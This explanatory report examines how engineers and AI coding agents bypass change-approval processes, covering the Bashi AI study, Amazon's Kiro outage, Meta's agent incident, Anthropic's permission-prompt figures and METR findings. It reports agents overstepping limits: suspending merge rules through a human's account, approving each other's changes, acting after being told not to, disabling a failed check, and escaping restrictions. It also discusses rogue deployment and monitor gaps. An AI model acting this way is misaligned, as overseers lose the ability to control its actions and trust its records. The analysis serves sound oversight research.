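Volkswagen's explanation proved much less credible. In September 2015, US regulators accused the company of fitting diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. The following month, Michael Horn, the head of its American business, told a congressional committee that this had not been a corporate decision and blamed "a couple of software engineers".

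In 2017 Volkswagen pleaded guilty to criminal charges in the United States and accepted a statement of facts that contradicted Horn. According to that statement, lower-level engineers objected to the software in 2006, and their supervisors supported them in escalating their objections. At a meeting that November, a more senior manager heard how the software worked, decided to go ahead, and told those present, in effect, not to get caught.

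US courts sentenced an engineer, James Liang, to 40 months in prison and a manager, Oliver Schmidt, to seven years. In 2023 a court in Munich gave a suspended sentence to Rupert Stadler, the former chief executive of Volkswagen's Audi brand, who admitted that he had let sales continue although he knew the cars might be rigged. In May 2025 a court in Braunschweig convicted four more former Volkswagen managers and engineers of fraud. It sent two of them to prison, including the former head of diesel engine development.

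Horn may have believed what he said, since he ran sales in America and the decisions were made in Germany. If he did, that is more worrying for anyone who has to judge such statements, because a sincere executive can repeat a false explanation from subordinates or headquarters.

The Volkswagen case is strong evidence that blaming a few engineers can be badly wrong. It is weaker evidence about bypassing internal approval, because managers had approved the software and deceived the regulator that was supposed to approve the cars. Internal controls at an AI company, such as requiring a second signature, would offer little protection against similar deception, because a manager would provide the signature.

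### Telling a lone engineer from a scapegoat

These two cases show that a company can blame its engineers wrongly, or for too much, but not that engineers never act alone. Both cases are famous partly because the company's first explanation was discredited. A company that correctly blamed one person would have left journalists and prosecutors much less to uncover, so we can't use these cases to estimate what share of such explanations are false. xAI's explanation of the February 2025 edit to Grok may well be accurate.

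They also don't show that managers do most of the bypassing if every bypass counts equally. Engineers outnumber managers and make far more changes, so they probably commit more of the small bypasses. The view is much more convincing as a claim about large releases, which one person can rarely carry out alone.

An investigator of a particular incident would want the access logs first, because they show which account made the change, when, and whether that account normally had permission to make it. But the logs record who typed the change, not who asked for it, so they tend to make every incident look like the work of a lone engineer. A complete record of edits to Volkswagen's engine software would have identified programmers, and if Musk did ask an employee to change Grok's prompt, the log would identify only the employee.

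Approval records can correct for this. If an engineer acted alone, there will probably be no request for review, or one that described the change misleadingly. If managers were involved, there may be an exemption, an approval dated after the release, or a message in which someone says the lawyers are fine with it. Murati could check Altman's claim because he named a department and she could ask the person who ran it. A more junior employee might not have dared to check. It would be safer to count an exemption only once the reviewing body has recorded it, so that employees don't have to decide whether to doubt the chief executive.

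The investigator would then need to know who else knew, and what they did about it. This evidence is in design documents, messages and meeting notes, and it was decisive in both of the older cases. How quickly managers acted matters a lot. A manager who reverses an unauthorised change within an hour of discovering it was probably surprised by it. By contrast, Google's cars were still recording Wi-Fi data in 2010, long after the engineer had told a senior manager.

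The useful documents on the Indian test would be Microsoft's record of who authorised it, the safety board's list of models submitted for review, and whatever OpenAI wrote when it advised against the test. If that advice reached a senior person at Microsoft before the test began, a manager knowingly bypassed the board. If it reached only a junior contact, the test could have been a product team's mistake.

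The Street View and Volkswagen documents became public because public authorities could demand them. xAI could voluntarily disclose the role and account permissions of the person who made the May 2025 edit to Grok, and when any manager first knew about it. That would do more to address sceptics' doubts than another assurance that the review process now works.

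## The view that slow approvals cause the bypass

Engineers and managers may both bypass approval because they are in a hurry and the process is slow. Critics of approval processes argue that staff bypass a sign-off when it takes too long, when nobody can explain how to get it, or when the reviewers never seem to catch anything. If they are right, a company that responds to every incident by adding another sign-off may cause more bypassing.

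A stricter review can stop fewer harmful changes if engineers bypass it more often. Suppose a team makes 100 changes a month, four of them harmful. If 95% of changes go through a quick review that catches half of the harmful ones, it stops an average of 1.9 harmful changes a month. The company then brings in a thorough review that catches 80% but takes a week. If half of the changes now bypass it, it stops only 1.6. The thorough review does better only if at least about 60% of changes still go through it.

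This assumes that engineers are equally likely to hide harmful and harmless changes. If they mostly hide changes they expect a reviewer to reject, the thorough review does even worse. But if the release software blocks every unreviewed change, the thorough review stops 3.2 of the four. The argument therefore applies mainly where approval depends on people's cooperation. At Bashi AI, for example, unapproved merges stopped once administrators could no longer switch off the merge rule.

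### Why staff use AI tools that nobody approved

Many surveys show why people turn to shadow AI. Particle.news' *Shadow AI Becomes Second-Largest Shadow IT Risk at Work, New Report Finds* reports that people mainly cited convenience and getting more done in a 2025 survey by 1Password, which sells password managers. IT Brief New Zealand's *Shadow AI use surges as staff trade security for speed* (2026) describes a survey by the security company BlackFog, in which 86% of employees used AI for work at least weekly and 60% would accept the security risks of an unapproved tool to work faster or meet a deadline. TechIntelPro's *Shadow AI Risks Rise* (2026) adds that 63% thought it acceptable to use AI without the IT department's oversight if the company offered no approved option.

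That last answer suggests that many people use unapproved AI because their employer has given them no tools, rather than because approval is slow. Help Net Security's *Shadow AI risks deepen as 31% of users get no employer training* draws the same conclusion from a survey by the computer maker Lenovo, in which many employees said their employers had not supplied AI tools or training. More than 70% of employees in that survey used AI every week, according to HRD's *Shadow AI rises as employees outpace workplace controls*. HRD's *Unsanctioned AI use outpaces employer guidance, data shows* reports that 41% of workers surveyed by the careers platform Resume Now said their employer had given them no AI tools, training or guidance. Faster approval would do little for these people unless their employers also provided decent tools.

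Slow approval is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the senior staff best placed to get a tool approved quickly also use unapproved ones. Journal of Accountancy's *Lurking in the shadows* describes a survey by the cybersecurity publication Cybernews in which 93% of executives and senior managers used unapproved AI tools. MarketingProfs notes that 57% in the same survey said their direct manager knew about and supported their use of unapproved tools. These employees may well think they have permission.

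Estimates of how common shadow AI is vary widely, partly because the surveys count different things.

| Sponsor | Sample | What the survey counted | Share | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1Password (security vendor) | 5,200 knowledge workers, 2025 | Had used unapproved AI tools | 27% | Particle.news |
| Cybernews (publication) | 1,003 employed US adults, August 2025 | Use AI tools for work that the employer has not approved | 59% | MarketingProfs |
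| Lenovo (computer vendor) | 6,000 full-time staff of large organisations in 12 countries, December 2025 and January 2026 | Use AI without the IT department's oversight | A fifth to a third | HRD |
| BlackFog (security vendor) | 2,000 employees in the UK and US, published January 2026 | Use AI tools that the employer has not sanctioned | 49% | IT Brief New Zealand |
| Resume Now (careers platform) | 1,020 workers, May 2026 | Use AI tools they found for themselves | 76% | HRD |

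Resume Now's figure is the highest, but it counts workers who found their own tools, and many of their employers had no clear rule against doing so. The vendors all sell products that a worried IT department might buy, so they have some interest in finding a problem. Even 1Password's figure, the lowest estimate, would mean that about one in four knowledge workers had used an unapproved tool.

A widely quoted MIT study found that only 40% of companies had bought official subscriptions to AI models, while employees at more than 90% of companies regularly used personal AI tools for work (Fortune, 2025). The second figure is the share of companies where this happens, not the share of employees who do it. The study also found that this shadow AI often gave a better return than official projects. It drew on public information about 300 projects, interviews at 52 organisations and a survey of 153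 senior leaders. By its own account, senior leaders often can't see shadow AI use, so they may not be the best people to judge its return.

These surveys are weak evidence about unsafe deployment. Someone who pastes a spreadsheet into a private chatbot may leak company data, but they haven't changed a product that other people use. The surveys show that ordinary employees will readily break a rule for convenience, but engineers might behave differently when their shortcut could break a service and colleagues and customers would notice.

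### Skunkworks and bootlegging

Engineers also build things without permission, and their employers are sometimes grateful afterwards. "Bootlegging" is a more accurate word for this than "skunkworks", which people often use. The original Skunk Works, a team at the aircraft maker Lockheed that designed a jet fighter during the Second World War, had management's backing.

The Post-it note is a famous example of work continued without approval. In 1968 an employee discovered a glue that was wrong for the project, and the company abandoned it. *Don't cramp my style!* (Criscuolo and ter Wal, 2017) describes how the inventor kept working on the glue in secret until a colleague helped find a use for it six years later.

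Companies usually assess new ideas early, and bootlegging delays that assessment. *Going underground* (Criscuolo, Salter and Ter Wal, 2014) argues that the delay helps people innovate, because they can explore unfamiliar territory and develop an idea before anyone judges it. The paper also examines whether success causes bootlegging instead, since successful inventors may have more freedom to run secret projects. *Bootlegging and Individual Innovation Performance* (Huang, Xiang and colleagues, 2022) reports that bootlegging improves people's innovative performance overall, and that people with both high creativity and high status benefit from it. People with high status can presumably recruit helpers more easily, and are more likely to keep their jobs if someone finds out.

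This research is more limited than its popularity suggests. In a thesis on bootlegging, Masoudnia (2012) found only a handful of earlier studies, mostly of one or a few cases, and most of the researchers approved of the practice. Researchers are also more likely to hear about successes, because people have little reason to reveal secret projects that failed. Innovative performance is also a poor guide to safety, since a bootlegger who produces more good ideas than their colleagues could still release something dangerous.

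Researchers usually attribute bootlegging to a lack of resources rather than to slow approval. In their account, companies set ambitious goals without providing enough resources, so some employees pursue those goals without permission. But *The nature of underground innovation* (de Jong, Mulhuijzen and Schemmann, 2025) describes behaviour that doesn't fit this explanation. Some people would probably carry on bootlegging even if their company had plenty of money and approved projects quickly.

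### The calculator that Apple had cancelled

In August 1993 Apple cancelled a secret project, and Ron Avitzur, a programmer who had spent a year on it as a contractor, was out of work. His badge still opened the doors, so he kept coming in, unpaid, to finish his part of it, a program that graphed equations. *The Graphing Calculator Story* (Avitzur, 2004) describes how he recruited Greg Robbins, a friend whose own Apple contract had just ended. Each told people that he reported to the other. When the facilities department found them and had their badges cancelled, they wore the cancelled badges to look like employees and followed real employees through the door.

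Dozens of people helped. Engineers lent them scarce prototype computers, and two professional testers volunteered on condition that nobody told their boss. One night they were visited by the engineer who prepared the master disk, from which factories copied software onto every new machine. He offered to add the program the day before production began, so that 30,000 computers would be in boxes before anyone noticed. Avitzur later wondered whether the engineer was joking. If the offer was serious, one person with the right access could have put unapproved software on Apple's computers.

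They didn't need his offer, because in October they showed the program to managers, who adopted it. Apple then assigned testers and translators and ran a usability study. Avitzur had been proud of his simple design, but after five days of watching beginners struggle with it, he and Robbins added more guidance. They finished in January 1994. Apple eventually shipped the program on more than 20 million machines, under a licence that made the arrangement legitimate in retrospect.

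Part of this story supports the complaint about slow approvals. Even after managers adopted the program, its developers had to keep sneaking into the building. To get badges, they needed a purchase order, which required a contract, which required approval from the lawyers, who would have thrown them out if they had known the truth. But Avitzur began the unauthorized work because Apple had cancelled his project, and a faster process would only have led to an earlier refusal.

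Avitzur is also telling his own success story, and the program reached customers in a less rebellious way than it was developed. He built it without permission, but Apple's own staff tested it before release. An engineer who secretly builds an AI feature and then submits it for the normal tests has done something similar, and usually poses little danger to users. Using the master disk to skip those tests would have been the kind of bypass that matters for safety.

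### What Google's surveys found about approval boards

The best-known evidence against heavy approval comes from DORA, a research group that studies how teams deliver software and has been part of Google Cloud since 2018. DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps* (2019) surveyed almost 1,000 people about the main application they worked on. They reported how often their organisation released changes and how long finished code took to reach production. They estimated what percentage of changes damaged the service and needed fixing, and how long restoring service took after a failure. DORA sorted respondents with similar answers into four groups, from low to elite performers.

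DORA found that respondents were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers if their organisation required a senior manager or an outside body, such as a change advisory board, to approve significant changes. It found no evidence that organisations with this kind of approval had fewer failed changes. It did find support for the idea that more approvals slow down releases, so teams save up their changes and release them in larger batches, which are riskier. Respondents who understood how to get a change approved, and were confident of getting it through in time, were 1.8 times more likely to be elite performers.

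The 2.6 figure compares how likely teams are to be low performers, not how often their changes fail. Low performers typically took between one and six months to get finished code into production. Time spent waiting for a board counts towards that delay, so a slow board makes a team more likely to be classed as a low performer even if its changes are excellent. Only 12% of respondents, roughly 120 people, were in this group. DORA's result on failed changes is more relevant to safety, but finding no evidence of a benefit is weaker than showing that there is none.

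The survey also cannot show that approval boards cause poor performance, and a larger sample would not change that. DORA notes that organisations often respond to bad releases by adding approvals, so the bad releases may have come first. A company with old, fragile systems may have both more failures and more reason to set up a board. DORA checked whether company size, industry and experience affected its results, but these are crude measures of how fragile or dangerous a system is. Each respondent described both the approval process and the results, so someone fed up with their employer might have rated both poorly.

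DORA recruited people through mailing lists, social media and their own contacts, and it acknowledges that this probably favoured teams already familiar with the methods it studies. A bigger gap for the argument about bypassing is that none of DORA's four measures counts changes that bypassed approval. A company could test the argument directly by giving faster approval to randomly chosen teams, then checking the logs of all its teams for unapproved changes.

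Other publications make the case sound more settled than it is. sysdesign-wiki, a site of engineering notes, quotes the book *Accelerate* as calling outside approval "worse than having no change approval process at all". But according to the site's summary, outside approval was correlated with slower releases and slower recovery, not with the share of changes that failed. Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking* calls approval boards largely ineffective, but it repeats the 2.6 figure, so it is only partly independent evidence. The UK's financial regulator, a more independent source, found that firms with smaller, more frequent releases had higher success rates than firms with longer release cycles, according to sysdesign-wiki. That could be because firms whose changes rarely fail feel able to release more often.

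DORA has since become more cautious about causal claims. Its *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), a survey of nearly 5,000 people, says it will use "comparisons" instead of "effects" to avoid false assurances about causation. It found that greater use of AI was associated with more software delivered and less stable releases. The analyst firm RedMonk points out that the 2025 edition dropped the low-to-elite groups, so it doesn't directly update the 2.6 figure. DORA's advice on approvals still relies on the 2019 results.

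Delays may matter more now than in 2019, because AI has greatly increased the amount of code waiting for review. *AI-generated changes create review bottlenecks in software delivery* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that teams feel this pressure, based on research by JetBrains, which sells programming tools. LinearB's *AI in software development* uses records of 8.1 million proposed changes, which are better evidence of delay than people's recollections, though LinearB is also a vendor. Changes from AI agents waited 17.6 hours for review to begin, compared with 3.4 hours for changes people wrote without AI. But only about a third of AI changes were merged within 30 days, so reviewers may have been putting off work they expected to reject.

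DORA's *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026) recommends replacing manual checkpoints with automated checks that nobody can skip. If the checks are good enough, this answers both sides of the argument, because engineers don't have to wait for manual approval and can't bypass the checks.

### Changes that a company cannot take back

AI more than doubled the number of changes that Spotify's engineers merged each month, and InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026) reports that the company responded by changing its testing, monitoring and capacity to reverse releases. Relying partly on reversing releases is sensible for a music service, because if a change breaks everyone's playlists, engineers can restore the old version after customers have lost about an hour of music.

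Defenders of slower approval reply that this doesn't hold for some AI releases. The value of reviewing a change before release is roughly *q* × (*hT* + *L*). Here *q* is the chance that the change is harmful and the review stops it, *h* is the harm it would do per hour while live, *T* is the number of hours until someone reverses it, and *L* is the harm that would remain after that. Good monitoring and quick reversal reduce *T*, so a company that has both loses little by keeping its review light if *L* is small, but these measures don't help much if *L* is large.

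Publishing a model's weights is the clearest case of a release that can't be undone. Once people have downloaded the weights, the company can't recall the copies, see how people use them, or stop anyone from training away the model's refusals. If a tester discovers a dangerous ability a week later, the company can take down its download page, but the existing copies will keep working. A few more weeks of testing before release could be well worth the delay. Companies also publish weights far less often than they edit prompts, so a slow review of weight releases needn't hold up everyday work.

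Many other changes are only partly reversible. An engineer can revoke an AI agent's access to email in seconds, but can't unsend the messages it has already sent. OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o, but couldn't undo anything users had already done with the model's encouragement. So a company has to consider both how easy a change is to reverse and what it could cause before someone reverses it.

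DORA's *Streamlining change approval* warns against putting all changes through the same process, because reviewers then can't concentrate on the ones that need close attention. It recommends identifying high-risk changes early and examining them more closely, and it keeps a role for approval boards in major decisions that trade speed against risk. It also recommends making the normal process fast enough to use in an emergency, which would remove one excuse for misusing break-glass access.

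Deciding which changes are high-risk is difficult. If engineers classify their own work, they have a reason to describe a risky change as safe to avoid the slow route. A company can reduce this incentive by automatically sending certain changes, such as any edit to a safety filter, down the slow route. It also needs to enforce that route with technical controls, because if the critics are right that slow approvals cause bypasses, engineers will try hardest to avoid the slowest route.

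## The view that approval now fails through AI agents

Some people now worry more about engineers who think they are following the rules than about those who knowingly avoid a slow approval process. An approval rule assumes that each account on a company's systems represents one person, and that this person looked at whatever the account approved. An engineer who works through AI agents can make both assumptions false without meaning to break the rules.

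Suppose Maria asks an agent to build a feature, and the agent proposes the change from her account. Her colleague Tom has told his agent to clear his backlog of reviews. Tom's agent reads the change, finds that the tests passed, and approves it from Tom's account. The log shows that one engineer wrote the change and another approved it, as the rule requires, but neither has read it. Nobody decided to bypass approval, and an auditor who checked the log would find nothing wrong.

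Engineers can also let an agent act without asking first, so that they get more done. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) cites a report by Anthropic that its Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. But if the agent uses the engineer's credentials, it can then do anything the engineer can do, including things the engineer would never have thought of. In one case based on Anthropic's internal incident log, a deployment failed a preliminary check, and the agent tried again with the check turned off.

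### The 71 approvals at Bashi AI

The most detailed evidence comes from Bashi AI, the start-up where unapproved merges into the main version stopped once the team left the merge rule switched on. Bashi AI makes software that analyses borrowers' confidential financial documents for credit funds. It was preparing for an outside audit, so Manji, its technical lead, had to be able to show who had approved each change. Manji was also running many parallel sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. These agents wrote changes, reviewed them, submitted approvals and merged code, mostly through Manji's own GitHub account.

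Manji studied all 786 pull requests that the company merged between 21 July and 16 October 2026. Agents were involved in at least four-fifths of them, judging by markers in the code and by which account opened them. Manji excluded routine updates by a software bot, then checked GitHub's records of the rest for an approval from an account other than the author's and a successful run of the required tests. Both had to come before the merge and apply to the exact version merged. This check didn't rely on GitHub's own enforcement, so it could find merges that the enforcement had missed.

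GitHub's records show which account acted, but not whether a person or an agent was using it. Manji therefore searched saved transcripts of agent sessions for commands that approved or merged a change, and matched them to events on GitHub. The transcripts went back to 14 September. A hand check of 30 matches found one error.

From 3 October, 263 changes went into the main version, and all of them formally met the approval rule. For 71 of them (27%), the only valid approval came from an agent using Manji's account. Of those 71 changes, 57 also carried markers of agent work, so one agent had approved another's work, although the record showed two people checking each other. By the end of the study, 43 of the 71 changes had reached production.

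For some of the 71 changes, Manji made the decision and an agent only passed it on. For others, Manji left the decision to an agent instructed to review the change critically. GitHub recorded both as ordinary approvals by the technical lead. Manji kept no separate note, so nobody can now tell how many of the changes a person considered. Manji does not report that any of the changes caused harm.

The other 192 merges had approvals from the accounts of the company's two other engineers. One of them told Manji that review agents read the code, ran the tests and drafted the review, and that the engineer then checked their findings and decided what to post. A person still makes the decision, but may miss whatever the agents missed. The engineer thought review was most useful when it involved testing a change on real data or running tests repeatedly. In one case, this exposed a test that failed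 three times out of five on the engineer's machine, although the automated run had passed.

Even a careful human reviewer's conditions could go unenforced. On 16 October this engineer approved two changes on the condition that someone fix a misleading figure. GitHub has no conditional approvals, so it treated both as ordinary approvals, and the changes went in without the fix.

### The 24 merges without proper evidence

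Compliance was lower outside the fully enforced period and the main version. From 28 September, when the team began working under the rule, 24 of 332 merges across all parts of the repository lacked a valid approval, a passed test or both when they were merged.

Seventeen of these were the unapproved merges into the main or production version from the days before the team began leaving enforcement on. Manji found suspensions of the rule in the transcripts, and agents had issued all of them. They could do so because they approved changes through Manji's account, which could also change the settings. During the same period, a merge script misread the test results for four changes and recorded them as passes. Three had failed, and the fourth had no test run that started before the merge.

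The remaining seven merges went into working branches, where engineers assemble a change before it reaches the main version. Six of them happened on 14 October, when an agent merged a chain of seven pull requests in 58 seconds, before tests had started on six of those requests. The rule did not cover working branches, so these merges did not violate it. The combined change then needed a new approval and a passed test to enter the main version, and it got both. Counting all 24 merges as violations would overstate the problem.

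Written instructions to the agents offered little protection. In August, an agent merged two pull requests after Manji had told it to do research and take no action. Manji found out through a routine query, not from the agent's report.

### Giving agents their own accounts

Manji's main proposal is to give each kind of agent a separate identity, so that the records distinguish agents from people. That is not enough on GitHub, because an account that can propose changes can also review them. The company would therefore list the people whose approvals count and set the merge rule to ignore approvals from any other account. Only people would be able to change the rule's settings. People would also record their decisions through a channel that agents can't use, because a record that an agent could have written is weak evidence that a person made the decision.

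These measures would have prevented the 71 ambiguous approvals and stopped agents from suspending the rule, but they wouldn't make anybody read the code. Someone could still approve an agent's work after a glance, and the record would correctly show that a person had clicked the button. Bashi AI had not tried the proposals, and three days after the study period ended, agents were still using Manji's account. Manji also points out that a technical lead who can approve changes, merge them and alter the settings can override the process with or without agents, though agents make it quicker.

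The study covers one start-up with a three-person engineering team, and only two weeks of full enforcement. Manji directed the agents, held the administrator rights, chose which incidents to record, and managed the two engineers who answered the survey. Manji also used Claude to help analyse the data and draft the text. The transcripts came only from Manji's machine, so agents may also have submitted approvals through the engineers' accounts undetected.

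Still, the count of 71 is fairly credible, because it comes from GitHub's records and the transcripts rather than from anyone's memory, and it is unflattering to the person who published it. It is almost no help in estimating the percentage at a company with thousands of engineers, where one person's account would rarely give so many approvals. But the same ambiguity will arise at any company that lets agents approve changes through people's accounts, and the company won't notice it by reading its approval records.

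### Amazon's outages

Evidence from large companies is less detailed and much more disputed. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that a system used by customers of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, was interrupted for 13 hours in mid-December 2025 after engineers let the company's AI coding tool, Kiro, make changes. The report cited people familiar with the matter, who said, according to a summary in The Standard, that Kiro had decided to "delete and recreate the environment".

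Amazon's AI coding agent, Kiro, normally needs two people to sign off before it can push a change, according to The Verge's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent’s mistake*. In the incident the article covers, Kiro had the permissions of the engineer operating it, which were broader than expected because of a human error.

Amazon replied that the cause was user error and "not AI". A misconfigured role had allowed too much access, and the company said this could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. It also said the event had affected only a service for tracking cloud spending, in one of its 39 regions. It called the newspaper's claim of a second AWS outage entirely false.

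The two sides disagree less about the December outage than their tone suggests. Amazon's explanation addresses why the tool had so much access, and is compatible with Kiro having made the change. Gizmodo quotes the company as calling it a "coincidence that AI tools were involved", and replies that a person could have made the same error but an AI agent made it. If The Verge's account is right, a two-person rule failed to stop the change because the agent had inherited an engineer's access. Amazon can fairly call that a permissions problem, and it is also the kind of failure that people who worry about agents predict. Amazon's new safeguards included mandatory peer review for production access, which suggests that one engineer's access had sometimes been enough before.

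In March 2026 Amazon and the Financial Times clashed again, this time over outages on Amazon's shopping site and app. *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database* (Nolan, 2026) reports that an internal document prepared for a meeting had cited "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents". Someone removed the reference before the meeting. According to Fortune (2026), the Financial Times had seen both versions.

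Amazon says that only one of the incidents it reviewed involved AI tools, and that none involved code written by AI. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The deletion could mean that Amazon played down the role of AI, or that somebody corrected an error in an early draft. The incident reports would probably show which, but Amazon has not published them.

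It is also unclear whether Amazon introduced a new sign-off rule. Another Fortune article (2026) describes an email from Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge of e-commerce services, who reportedly planned to require more senior engineers to sign off on AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. Amazon denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. NDTV, drawing on a Business Insider report about internal documents, describes a broader measure, a 90-day "code safety reset" in which engineers had to get two reviews before deploying changes to 335 critical systems.

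These accounts can be reconciled because a stricter rule for all changes to critical systems isn't a rule about AI tools, so Amazon's denial could be literally true. There is reasonable evidence that Amazon tightened approval on its most important retail systems, but weak evidence that it adopted a special rule for AI-assisted changes.

A smaller case is less ambiguous because the engineer took the blame. Alexey Grigorev was using Claude Code to update a website when it began deleting the live site, including a database with years of course material. A setup mistake on a new laptop had caused the automation to mix up real systems with ones that were safe to delete. Grigorev recovered the data with help from AWS. Nolan quotes his admission that he had "over-relied on the AI agent". He had let it both make and carry out the changes, which removed the checks that should have prevented the deletion.

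### The agent that gave advice at Meta

In March 2026, an AI agent's forum post contributed to a serious security incident at Meta. An employee had asked a technical question on an internal forum, and a software engineer used an in-house agent to analyse it. The agent then posted an answer without the engineer's approval, according to internal documents seen by the news site The Information.

Another employee followed the advice. The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta* reports that this exposed sensitive company and user data for nearly two hours to employees who were not authorised to see it. Meta rated the incident Sev 1, its second-highest severity level. It said that nobody had misused user data and that there was no evidence that anyone had exploited the access.

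Both publications called the agent "rogue", which makes the incident sound more dramatic than it was. The only approval the agent skipped was for a forum post. A person then acted on the post, which was labeled as AI-generated. It is unclear from the published accounts whether that person's change needed approval. If it didn't, bad advice from a colleague could have exposed the same data.

Asking the engineer to approve the post would have helped only if the engineer had spotted the mistake. Reviewing the change that exposed the data would have been a better safeguard because it works whoever gave the advice. The same is true of the incident at Amazon in which an engineer relied on an outdated wiki. In both cases the agent affected a live system through an employee, so restricting the agent's own permissions would not have been enough.

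### What a 93% approval rate means

Many coding agents ask for permission before they run a command or change a file, which in principle keeps a person in charge of everything the agent does. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of these prompts. The company links this to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

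The 93% acceptance rate alone doesn't show that users are tired or careless. If 7% of the commands should have been refused, a perfectly attentive user would also accept 93%. Most commands that a coding agent runs are routine, so we'd expect even careful people to accept most of them. Anthropic doesn't say how many prompts the figure covers or over what period. The figure also describes individual commands in one product, so it isn't evidence of how often engineers approve a colleague's pull request without careful review, let alone of how carefully a company decides to launch a model.

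An experiment described in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) is much better evidence. A research vendor gave coding work to 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, although approving it had no real effect. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts, which is consistent with fatigue.

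The testers worked in an artificial environment with nothing of their own to lose, so engineers on a live system may well be more careful. Anthropic also had an interest in the result because it was arguing for auto mode, in which a separate AI classifier checks potentially risky actions so that the user doesn't have to. The classifier blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. The testers caught only six that it missed, so having a tester check every command as well would have raised the share blocked by less than one percentage point.

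In an earlier test, the classifier let through 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone further than its user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly counted the user as having consented. For example, a user who asks an agent to tidy up a pull request hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production themselves.

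Other figures from Anthropic help to explain that advice, which may seem odd after an experiment in which people missed most of the danger. By August 2026, users were accepting 97% of requests to run individual commands but rejecting 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval. Some of those rejections were probably about taste rather than safety, but people seem to use their judgement more when an agent asks about something substantial. A company might therefore benefit more from requiring a few approvals at important moments than from requiring hundreds of small ones.

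Constant prompts also encourage the kind of avoidance that critics of slow approvals describe. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips the prompts. Users are allowed to do this unless their employer forbids it, but it removes the only point at which a person would have seen a command before it ran.

### Agents with an employee's permissions

If people often approve without looking, the limits on what an agent can do at all matter more. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems for dangerous capabilities, examined the use of agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between mid-February and mid-March 2026. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they used and monitored those models.

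In *A CEO Perspective on METR's Frontier AI Risk Findings*, Meyers, who runs the American law firm Akerman, reports that METR saw none of the four companies impose strict, universal limits on agents' permissions or mandatory human review. Agents typically had much the same permissions as whoever launched them. One company did give its agents separate login credentials with tailored limits, a version of what Manji later proposed. Meyers also cites a related METR survey in which roughly 40% of people who work with advanced agents let them run any command for low-stakes work.

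Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* states the finding about oversight a little more cautiously, saying METR was not aware of any company with strict requirements. That wording is safer because METR depended on what the companies showed it. The companies could withdraw without explanation and redact or anonymise private details, and METR tried not to invite comparisons between them. Readers therefore can't tell which company used separate credentials.

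Even without a universal limit, a company might give agents broad access to research code and still protect its release system well. At a company where no employee can deploy a change alone, an agent with an employee's permissions can't either, unless it can also use a second person's account.

METR's overall conclusion was more worrying: internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) adds that the agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one running against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected this reassurance to weaken within months.

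*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends that independent evaluators work inside AI companies and test whether agents can get around the restrictions on them. One reason it gives is an incident in which OpenAI's models escaped internet restrictions during internal testing and broke into another company's systems.

People have also handed a lot of monitoring to AI. Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week, and staff read about 50 of them, according to figures collected by Pistillo and colleagues. This is mostly a search for harmful behaviour after the fact, so it doesn't show that people have stopped approving changes. But people could easily miss an agent's unauthorised action if the monitors didn't rank it highly.

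Pistillo and colleagues found that, as of November 2026, senior staff and safety committees still made major decisions such as whether to deploy a model, although they expected companies to start delegating these too. The argument that agents have undermined approval is therefore much stronger for everyday code changes than for launches. But the people who approve launches increasingly rely on agents to build the tests and summarise the results, so an agent's mistake could mislead them even though they make the final decision.

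## How often it happens

No one has published a rate at which staff at AI companies bypass approval, and outsiders can't calculate one, because they would need to know how many changes a company made and how many of those bypassed approval. Companies rarely disclose bypasses and may not know about most of them, because a harmless bypass gives nobody a reason to check the logs.

The number of changes is nearly as hard to find. Vercel's largest repository receives over 400 pull requests a week, according to the company's post *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review*. Anthropic merges over 30,000 changes a day, according to a company post that Manji cites. Those figures exclude settings edited in a control panel and permissions granted to an agent with a click. Prompts are a partial exception, because Anthropic publishes past system prompts for its Claude chat products.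 Willison (2026) turned them into a dated record of edits in *Claude system prompts as a git timeline*, so anyone can count the published versions. But an unapproved edit that lasted an hour would probably never appear in that record.

### The public cases

Aviation and healthcare have formal systems for collecting reports of near misses as well as accidents. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) points out that AI incident databases are voluntary and rely largely on public information. If neither the company nor a journalist describes an incident, the databases are likely to miss it.

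Entries in incident databases can also be hard to count. The AI Incident Database and the OECD both list the bad advice an AI agent gave at Meta in March 2026, so adding up their entries would count that incident twice. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1471* relies on one news article and describes most of the events as alleged. The OECD's *Meta AI Agent Causes Unauthorized Data Exposure in Sev 1 Security Incident* is more confident, though its text is labelled as AI-generated, and it cites attacks by other agents as one reason for its classification.

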